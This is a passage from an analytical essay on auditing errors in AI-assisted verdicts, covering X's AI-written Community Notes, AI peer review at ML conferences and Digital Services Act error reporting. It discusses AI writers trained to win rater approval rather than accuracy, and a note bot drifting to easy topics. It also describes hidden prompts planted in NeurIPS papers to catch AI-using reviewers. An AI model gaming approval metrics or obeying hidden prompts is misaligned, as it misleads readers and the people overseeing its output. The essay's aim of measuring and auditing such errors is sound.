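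R Street also estimates that X would show another 6,193 AI notes if volunteers rated the 7,040 that have too few ratings. R Street calls this estimate conservative, but it assumes that the neglected notes would do as well as the ones people chose to rate. Some were probably neglected because they were dull or unnecessary. X could test the assumption by sending raters a random sample of the neglected notes.

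### What people change in an AI draft

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to write a new version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of the notes on 10,600 posts up to 5 May. They used language models to classify the suggestions and judge whether Grok had adopted them.

About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all. Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the editorial suggestions. It adopted only 1.2% of suggestions based on moral or personal values, and 4% of objections to the use of AI. People can therefore influence a draft's evidence and wording much more easily than they can get it dropped.

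Later versions scored higher for helpfulness than first drafts. De and colleagues credit human feedback, which probably helped, but they had no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without suggestions. Grok may have improved some notes just by making a second attempt. Drafts with low initial scores also improved the most, as they would if some had scored badly by chance. Withholding suggestions for a random subset of the drafts Grok revises would separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of a second attempt.

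Only 1.8% of these notes achieved helpful status and reached readers. A typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, half the number a note usually needs. Most people who rated a first version didn't rate the second.

De and colleagues regard collaborative notes as complementary, because 76.5% of the posts that received one had no other note. The doubt about the Community Writer's figures applies here too, and may be stronger, because 83.3% of the people rating collaborative notes had already earned the right to write their own. These volunteers were the most likely to have written a note if they hadn't been correcting Grok's.

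### Why raters' approval isn't accuracy

A "helpful" verdict means that people with different viewpoints liked a note. This is harder to achieve than a simple majority and probably filters out many one-sided claims. But few raters will have checked every source, and people who disagree about politics can still share a misconception. A false note that cites a respectable newspaper in a calm tone might satisfy both sides.

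Raters' reasons suggest that AI notes do well on presentation. In Li and Bakker's matched comparison, people more often praised the sources of AI notes and less often called the notes argumentative or speculative, but they were no less likely to call them incorrect. Among unfavourable ratings, the average share with that complaint was 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. R Street Institute also found almost identical shares, at 31.9% and 31.6%. These figures count only complaints, so they miss any errors that raters didn't notice.

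Both studies found that raters dismissed AI notes as unnecessary more often than human-written ones. Some of these AI notes corrected jokes or rhetorical remarks as if they were meant literally. An AI can misread a post and still write a note in which every sentence is accurate, so an accuracy check needs to cover whether the post called for a note as well as whether the note's claims are true.

True notes can also fail to be rated helpful, so a note without that rating isn't necessarily a bad one. Agents of Influence, DiResta's newsletter, describes a false story about a politician's health that drew more than a hundred proposed notes on popular posts. When she checked, about 2% of them had been rated helpful, and her own bot's note had received five ratings.

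Readers can also see notes that raters never approved. Columbia Journalism Review reported on a mistaken note by Zesty Walnut Grackle about a video of a "No Kings" protest. Raters never approved the note, but it spread as a screenshot. A platform that counts errors only in published notes would miss this one.

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in which 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. That study appeared before X allowed AI writers. Their own evaluation of the Community Writer reports approval, speed, views and use of ratings, but does not include a comparison with ground truth.

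### When approval becomes the target

X has presented ratings as a way to improve the AI writers. In its announcement, quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), it said that raters' feedback would help to develop more accurate and less biased AI, and called this "a powerful feedback loop". The Community Writer does this by using ratings to choose posts, train its model, filter drafts and delete failures.

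Training an AI note writer on raters' approval will improve accuracy to the extent that raters reward it. If they also reward tone, length or familiar sources, training will favour those too, and inaccurate notes may benefit more than accurate ones. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are accurate. Raters approve 30% of the accurate drafts and 10% of the inaccurate ones, so X shows 280 notes, 10 of them inaccurate. Training then makes every draft more appealing without correcting any errors, and raters approve 45% of the accurate drafts and 30% of the inaccurate ones. X shows 435 notes, 30 of them inaccurate. The approval rate has risen from 28% to 43.5%, but the error rate among shown notes has nearly doubled, from 3.6% to 6.9%.

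Those numbers are invented, and the real effect could go the other way. Raters penalise poor sourcing, and fooling people on both sides of an argument is harder than fooling one side. The Community Writer also has a filter that checks evidence directly by comparing images in a post with those in the cited source. But once an operator has trained an AI to win approval, more approval alone doesn't show that the AI has become more accurate. The operator needs a measure it hasn't used in training, such as a random sample of notes checked by experts who see neither the ratings nor the author.

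Quotas create a similar incentive for developers. DiResta built her bot to correct election rumours, but it began writing about health partly to increase its number of successful notes. Notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour did well, while notes defending COVID-19 vaccines had a very hostile reception. A writer following this incentive can raise its success rate by moving away from the posts where corrections matter most. An operator should therefore report success rates by topic and track changes in the mix of topics.

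### Similar reviews at ICLR 2026

Conference reviewing raises the same problem of finding a measure independent of the people and the AI. An analysis of reviews at ICLR 2026 found that AI reviews resembled one another. If the resemblance extends to their judgements, several AI reviews contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Under the previous section's correction for correlated judgements, three reviews are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones if the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.2, but only about 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. An area chair who sees three AI reviews make the same criticism may therefore have little more evidence than one review would provide. This is close to the shared signal described earlier, even though no two reviews are identical. Similar wording doesn't prove that the scores share errors, so a conference would have to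 estimate the correlation by comparing the scores with independent assessments of the papers.

The same analysis found that human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. But area chairs base their decisions partly on the human scores, so this result doesn't show that human reviewers judge papers better. If an area chair accepted every paper whose average human score was above a certain level, human scores would predict the decisions perfectly, even if the reviewers had chosen them at random. A fairer test would compare both sets of scores with the decisions of a second committee that had seen neither.

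### What the AAAI-26 survey can't measure

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, ran a pilot of AI reviewing and received 5,834 responses to a survey about it. A survey of that size can show which parts of the reviews people found useful and what irritated them. It is also the only way to learn some things that logs can't record, such as whether a reviewer felt pressure to agree with the AI.

How much people like an AI's output doesn't show whether it changed their judgement. A reviewer may like an AI review and keep the score they had in mind, or dislike it and still lower their score. At ICML, reviewers credited language models with improvements that area chairs didn't see.

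Satisfaction ratings also cannot reveal an error that the respondent missed. Someone who accepts a false claim about a paper's method will probably report that the review was helpful, and may be more satisfied the more convincing the claim is. Authors know enough to spot many such errors, but they also have a reason to prefer a lenient review to a correct one. People with strong opinions about AI may also be more likely to respond, even when the number of responses is large.

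A conference could fill these gaps with little extra work. It could withhold the AI review from a random sample of papers and, for the remaining papers, ask a random subset of reviewers for a score before they see the AI review. Experts could then check the AI's claims about a small number of papers. The organisers could compare each reviewer's satisfaction with how the AI review changed their score, and see whether the reviewers it misled were less satisfied with it.

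## Audits: finding the AI errors that users and raters miss

People can't mention an error in a survey or report it if they haven't noticed it, so complaints, appeals and corrections understate how often a platform is wrong. People mostly check an item when somebody doubts it, so errors that nobody suspects go uncounted. Statisticians call this *verification bias*.

Suppose a platform publishes 10,000 hybrid verdicts in a month. Of these, 500 are wrong, and users report 50. An operator who counts only reported errors gets an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. The other 450 errors are among the 9,950 verdicts that nobody reported.

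The number of user reports also doesn't reliably show whether errors are rising or falling. If a better model cuts the errors from 500 to 250 and users report 20% of them instead of 10%, the operator still receives 50 reports. If the errors stay at 500 but readers come to trust the verdicts and report only 5%, reports fall to 25 and the platform seems to have improved.

People also report some kinds of error more than others. If a platform wrongly removes someone's video, that person usually finds out and has a reason to appeal. When moderators wrongly leave a video up, no particular person has the same reason to complain. A shopper who buys bad headphones after reading a misleading summary may blame the manufacturer rather than the summary.

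### Checking verdicts that nobody contested

The most direct audit is to have experts check a random sample of verdicts. The operator lists every verdict from a given period, including those nobody contested, and draws some at random. Experts then judge each item without seeing the AI signal, the published verdict or any complaints. The estimated error rate is the share of published verdicts that the experts contradict.

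In the example, the operator already knows about 50 errors, so it can sample only the unreported verdicts. If it checks 400 of them and finds 18 errors, the rate is 4.5%, which implies about 450 undetected errors. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 290 to 700.

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An operator who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore rule out error rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. In general, finding no errors in *n* checks rules out only rates much above 3/*n*, so ruling out rates much above 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

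The method assumes that the experts are right, but when errors are rare, even good experts can distort the result. Suppose 1% of verdicts are wrong. The experts recognise 90% of these, but they also mark 2% of the correct verdicts as wrong. They would report an error rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and most of the verdicts they marked as wrong would be correct. A second expert should therefore recheck every alleged error, and also some of the verdicts that the first expert passed.

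Checks of uncontested items do find errors that several people have missed. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, found at least 100 fabricated citations across 51 of them, about 1% of those it scanned. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

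That 1% is a minimum for one kind of error, and a paper with a fake citation may still have sound results. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in such findings. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive said that ICLR had hired the company to check submissions after it found 50 fabricated citations in papers under review there. But anyone can easily verify such findings by looking up whether the cited papers exist.

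AI can make these checks cheaper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for objective mistakes in papers from three AI publication venues, and reports that the model proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. A platform could run such a checker on everything it publishes and send the flagged items to experts. Experts would still need to examine a random sample of the unflagged items, especially if the checker resembles the AI that made the errors.

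### Asking people who never saw the AI signal

Experts are expensive, so an operator may prefer to have ordinary raters judge a random sample of published items again. These second raters must not see the AI signal or the published verdict. When they disagree with that verdict, an expert decides who is right.

The expert is necessary because the first verdict may be right in most disagreements. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts, volunteers who saw the AI's answers gave 226 wrong verdicts, 130 of which repeated an error by the AI. Suppose new volunteers judge the same posts without AI and get 70% of them right, whether or not the first verdict was right. They would contradict 158 of the wrong verdicts, but also 232 of the 774 right ones. An expert who settled these 390 disagreements would find 158 errors by checking only 39% of the posts. The audit would miss the other 68 errors, including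 39 of the 130 that came from the AI.

People also disagree a lot without AI. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees in 2021. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, and the second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the first had accepted, according to the organisers' blog post (NeurIPS, 2021). The conference planned to accept a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a "fatal flaw", and it rejected four papers on that ground. Most of the other disagreements were presumably about merit, which competent reviewers can judge differently.

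An operator needs to know how often two raters disagree when neither has seen the AI's output. It can collect two of these blind ratings for some items and compare that disagreement rate with the rate between blind raters and raters who saw the output. If raters who saw the output agree with the AI clearly more often than blind raters do, the AI has probably influenced them.

Blind second ratings work only if the new raters don't make the same mistake. A false story that looks true to almost everyone will pass both times. The raters must also be blind in practice, which is hard to ensure if they can find the published verdict online or paste the item into a chatbot.

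### Planting known errors

In a third kind of audit, the operator puts errors of its own into the queue, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before publication. The share they catch gives an estimate of how many real errors they miss:

real errors missed = real errors caught × (1 − share of plants caught) / share of plants caught

Suppose reviewers reject 125 wrong AI drafts in a month and catch 20 of 100 planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 125 are a fifth of all the wrong drafts, and reviewers missed another 500. Because the catch rate comes from only 100 planted errors, allowing for chance gives a range of about 310 to 810 missed drafts.

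Airport security routinely uses this method. Software projects the image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and tells the screener afterward that the threat was artificial. This may improve attention as well as measure it, because people who expect to find something may look harder. If so, the measured detection rate wouldn't apply to a queue without planted items.

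In an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University reports the experiment in his survey *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review*, and Kim and colleagues cite it. According to Shah's slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), his team wrote a paper in three variants, each with one major error in a key contribution. The errors were in the main text, which reviewers are expected to read. The team submitted the variants to the conference between 2022 and 2024, with the agreement of its programme chairs.

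The other 78 reviews differed in how they treated the flawed part. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), an account of a talk by Shah, reports that 54 reviewers made no comment on it and 19 considered it sound. With the one successful review, these numbers account for only 74 of the 79 reviews, and Makkuni attaches them to the most blatant of the three errors, so the breakdown may not be exact. The difference matters because a reviewer who never mentions a proof gives no sign of having checked it, while one who calls it sound gives later readers a reason not to check.

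The figure of one in 79 comes from reviews that covered three errors in versions of a single paper, so it isn't a general rate at which reviewers catch errors. Shah names generalisability as an important limitation. Some reviewers may also have noticed the error but written about other problems. The experiment had no AI signal, so it shows how little human review can catch even without one. To learn whether AI makes reviewers less attentive, an operator has to give reviewers the same planted errors with and without the signal.

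An audit's result depends largely on which errors are planted. GPT-4 found one of Shah's three errors consistently, another only sometimes and with steering, and the third never, so an auditor who planted only one of them could have made it look excellent or useless. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms and notes that nobody knows how these errors compare with those in real papers.

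An auditor who needs many planted errors can have an AI write them. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract a claim from a real paper and alter the text to introduce an error. They kept only the altered versions that passed several filters. According to Shah's slides, the collection has 713 papers with errors. But errors that one AI invents may be easier or harder for another AI to find than errors made by people, so a platform should base some of its planted errors on ones it has found in its own verdicts.

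Errors planted in the same item might interfere with each other, since an obvious error could distract a reviewer from a subtle one. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), each altered copy of a paper contained four errors. AI reviewers detected an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other three was blatant rather than clear. The 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from −11.8 to 1.2 points, so the effect could be zero. Planting only one error per item prevents interference but requires more items.

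Planted material can also hurt bystanders. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes how a NeurIPS reviewer, Auer, found hidden instructions in a paper and recommended rejecting it because he thought the authors had put them there. The organisers had added them to catch reviewers who used AI. Auer withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper and learning from Reddit that other reviewers had seen it too. An operator who shows moderators false AI outputs can avoid this problem by using settled or made-up cases.

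### Estimating errors from the overlap between two checkers

The fourth method needs neither plants nor experts who find everything. Two people independently check the same set of items, and the operator compares their lists. Suppose the first checker finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second checker found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Her 50 are then half of the total:

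estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two checkers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so they both missed about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch of animals, then counting how many in a second catch have marks. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the total here is roughly 84 to 115, so both checkers may have missed as few as four errors or as many as 35.

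The calculation assumes that one checker is no more likely to find an error if the other has found it. A shared AI signal breaks this assumption. Suppose there are 200 errors, and an AI has marked 100 of the affected items as doubtful and the other 100 as fine. Both checkers see these marks and look closely only at the doubtful items. They find 60 and 50 errors there, with 30 in common, as before. The operator again estimates a total of 100 errors and believes the checkers missed 20, when they missed 120.

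More generally, if p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' average chances of finding an error, the estimate comes out at about:

true total × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + covariance)

The covariance is positive when the two checkers tend to find the same errors. In the example with 200 errors, p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.075, so the estimate is half the true total. If the checkers specialise in different kinds of error, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

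Hiding the AI signal from both checkers removes only one cause of the problem, because some errors are hard for everybody to find. The seven omissions in Litvak's test are an extreme case. They were on nobody's list, so comparing lists could not have revealed them, and Litvak knew of them only because he had made them. An auditor can test the overlap method by planting errors in the same way. If the items contain 40 planted errors and the two checkers' overlap on them suggests a total of 25, the estimate for real errors is probably too low as well.

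### Corrections that never appear

All four methods start from verdicts that a platform has published. But a fact-checking programme can also fail by publishing nothing about a false post, and a random sample of its notes will never include such a failure. To measure these errors of omission, the auditor has to sample posts, and the result depends heavily on how the auditor selects them.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made such a count before the US midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts on 19 October that matched false claims in its database. By the next day, 13 carried a Community Note and 176 (93.1%) did not. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes NewsGuard as saying that X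 failed to flag 93.1% of "false claims", but the figure is a share of posts. NewsGuard was tracking only 27 claims about the midterms, so many of the posts must have repeated the same ones.

The posts all repeated claims that NewsGuard had noticed and debunked, about an election on which raters with different politics seldom agree, so they were not a random sample of falsehoods on X. Notes may well work better on scams or faked photographs. The count was also taken at one point in time, and some posts might have received a note later. Delay can't explain every case, since one false post about voting hours in Dallas County had gone more than seven months without a note and had over 270,000 views.

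NewsGuard's earlier count, from the first week of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, found notes on 32% of posts, but the fall to 6.9% doesn't show that Community Notes got worse. The earlier sample was the 250 most-engaged posts on ten false narratives, and popular posts attract more people who might write or rate a note.

Neither count shows why a false post has no visible note. Nobody may have written one, too few people may have rated it, or the raters may have disagreed. AI note writers can help with the first problem, but they may make the second worse and can do little about the third.

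A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026 was mostly a case of the third. Posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Over the two updates, he received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

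*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) used X's public data, downloaded on 10 June, and found 60 notes on 29 posts that spread a rumour about the election. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the rumour, including 13 written entirely by AI, but X displayed none of the 60. NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classed nearly all of them as having too little consensus rather than too few ratings.

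Unlike NewsGuard, DiResta started from proposed notes, so her sample leaves out any post that repeated the same rumour but had no proposed note. Her 29 posts can't show how often false posts go uncorrected, but they do show that a correction can fail even after dozens of people have found the error. These errors don't count as undetected by the definition used here, because the platform had the right answer in its records but didn't show it.

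DiResta blames party-line disagreement, which lets one side block a note stating a basic fact. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how left- and right-leaning raters scored the 51 accurate notes, and she worked from the notes and their status history instead. She also mentions that a post may reach too few people with different views to produce a verdict, though she doubts this happened here because the posts were so popular. Lowering the bar for agreement could also lead X to show false notes, since eight of the 60 notes it didn't show defended the rumour.

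AI also made an error in this case. X's collaborative note tool drafted a note for a post with 2.9 million views, confirming that results had shown a batch in which Pratt received no votes. News sites had briefly displayed those numbers, so the sources supported the screenshot, but the claim that he had received no votes was false. An auditor who checked only whether the note matched its sources might have passed it. The tool later corrected the note, and raters never approved the wrong version.

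An older study comes closer to measuring how often accurate notes fail to appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit and prominent critic of X, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections. Fortune (2024) reports that X failed to display accurate notes on 209 of them, or 74%. Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* (2024), which carried X's reply, mentions studies in which posts with a note were 60% less likely to be shared. Both findings can be true, because notes can reduce sharing where they appear and still be missing from most of the posts that need them.

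To estimate a rate for the whole platform, an operator would have to draw posts at random and have experts decide which ones needed a note. If one post in 200 needed one, finding as many as NewsGuard's 189 would take about 37,800 checks. The operator can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from widely viewed posts, or from those that users have doubted, but must then weight the results to correct for this and still include some posts that nobody has doubted.

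### What "community" and "reviewed" lead readers to believe

Readers see a label but none of these error rates, and may infer from the label how much checking took place. "Community" in Community Notes accurately describes the people who approve a note, but not necessarily its writer. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a visible note had only notes written by AI (see the earlier section). The label also doesn't show whether raters opened the sources or just liked the note's tone.

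The label "peer-reviewed" raises similar doubts. Authors who insisted on ICML's conservative policy could expect people to write their reviews, but in one comparison by Kim and colleagues, the detection program Pangram classed only 52.2% of reviews under that policy as human-written. The true share may be higher. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five such detectors, which often classed human-written reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. But even perfect detection wouldn't show whether a reviewer had taken the verdict from a model.

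A platform that labels a verdict "reviewed by a person" relies on that person to be honest about how they reached it. Kim and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 respondents in which over half of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own work. They suggest that conferences let reviewers declare specific uses of AI on a form without stigma, such as checking a particular proof with a model. A platform's own logs would be better evidence, because they can show details that the label omits, such as that a moderator approved an AI verdict four seconds after opening it.

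A label can also be lost when people share content elsewhere. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Senator Ted Cruz based a post on screenshots of the unapproved "No Kings" note described earlier, then later deleted it. A platform could print "proposed, not approved" across the text of a draft so that the label appears in any screenshot.

More precise labels are easy to write. The Straits Times marks the bullet points above its article on NewsGuard as "AI generated", so readers know which part of the page an AI wrote, but not whether an editor checked it. A note could carry the label "Written by AI, rated helpful by 14 people, sources not independently checked". Readers may not act on such labels, since the radiologists mentioned earlier relied on advice just as much when it carried an AI label.

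An operator can test its labels on a mix of right and wrong verdicts from cases it has already settled, randomly varying which label readers see on each verdict. It can ask readers how many people they think checked the sources and compare their answers with the logs. It should also record whether readers believe the verdict, separately for right and wrong verdicts, because a label that makes readers doubt everything equally would protect them from some errors but also lead them to doubt corrections they should have believed.

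### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that automate content moderation to report the purposes of that automation, indicators of its accuracy, its possible rate of error and any safeguards. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, which can reveal, for example, that a system works well in English but badly in Maltese.

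The Act doesn't prescribe how to find the errors. A platform could calculate its "rate of error" from a random sample of all automated decisions or from successful appeals, although in the example at the start of this section the first rate would be ten times the second. TikTok's figure of "fewer than 5%" of removals reversed is based on appeals. A useful report would state how the platform drew its sample, who decided what was correct, and whether those people had seen the AI's decision.

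Platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. These numbers leave out the errors that human reviewers upheld. If an AI wrongly removes a video and the moderator who handles the appeal agrees with it, the platform counts the case as a complaint without merit. The Commission found that platforms reversed 30% of appealed decisions, but this doesn't show how many of the other 70% were wrong. The Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but a moderator who starts from the AI's decision may be influenced by it as much as the volunteers in the experiments were.

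The closest thing to a published count of upheld errors comes from disputes that users take to certified out-of-court bodies. Article 24 requires platforms to report the number and outcomes of these disputes, some of which concern decisions that a platform's own reviewers had already confirmed. The users who go this far are again those with the strongest doubts, so the outcomes can show that upheld errors exist but not how common they are.

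A platform could estimate that rate with little extra work by sending a random sample of rejected appeals to moderators who see neither the AI's decision nor the first reviewer's. Suppose users appeal 1,000 decisions and the platform reverses 300. If a blind check of 200 of the 700 rejected appeals finds 20 wrong decisions, the platform has upheld about 70 errors. Its reversal count then leaves out nearly a fifth of the errors among appealed decisions alone.
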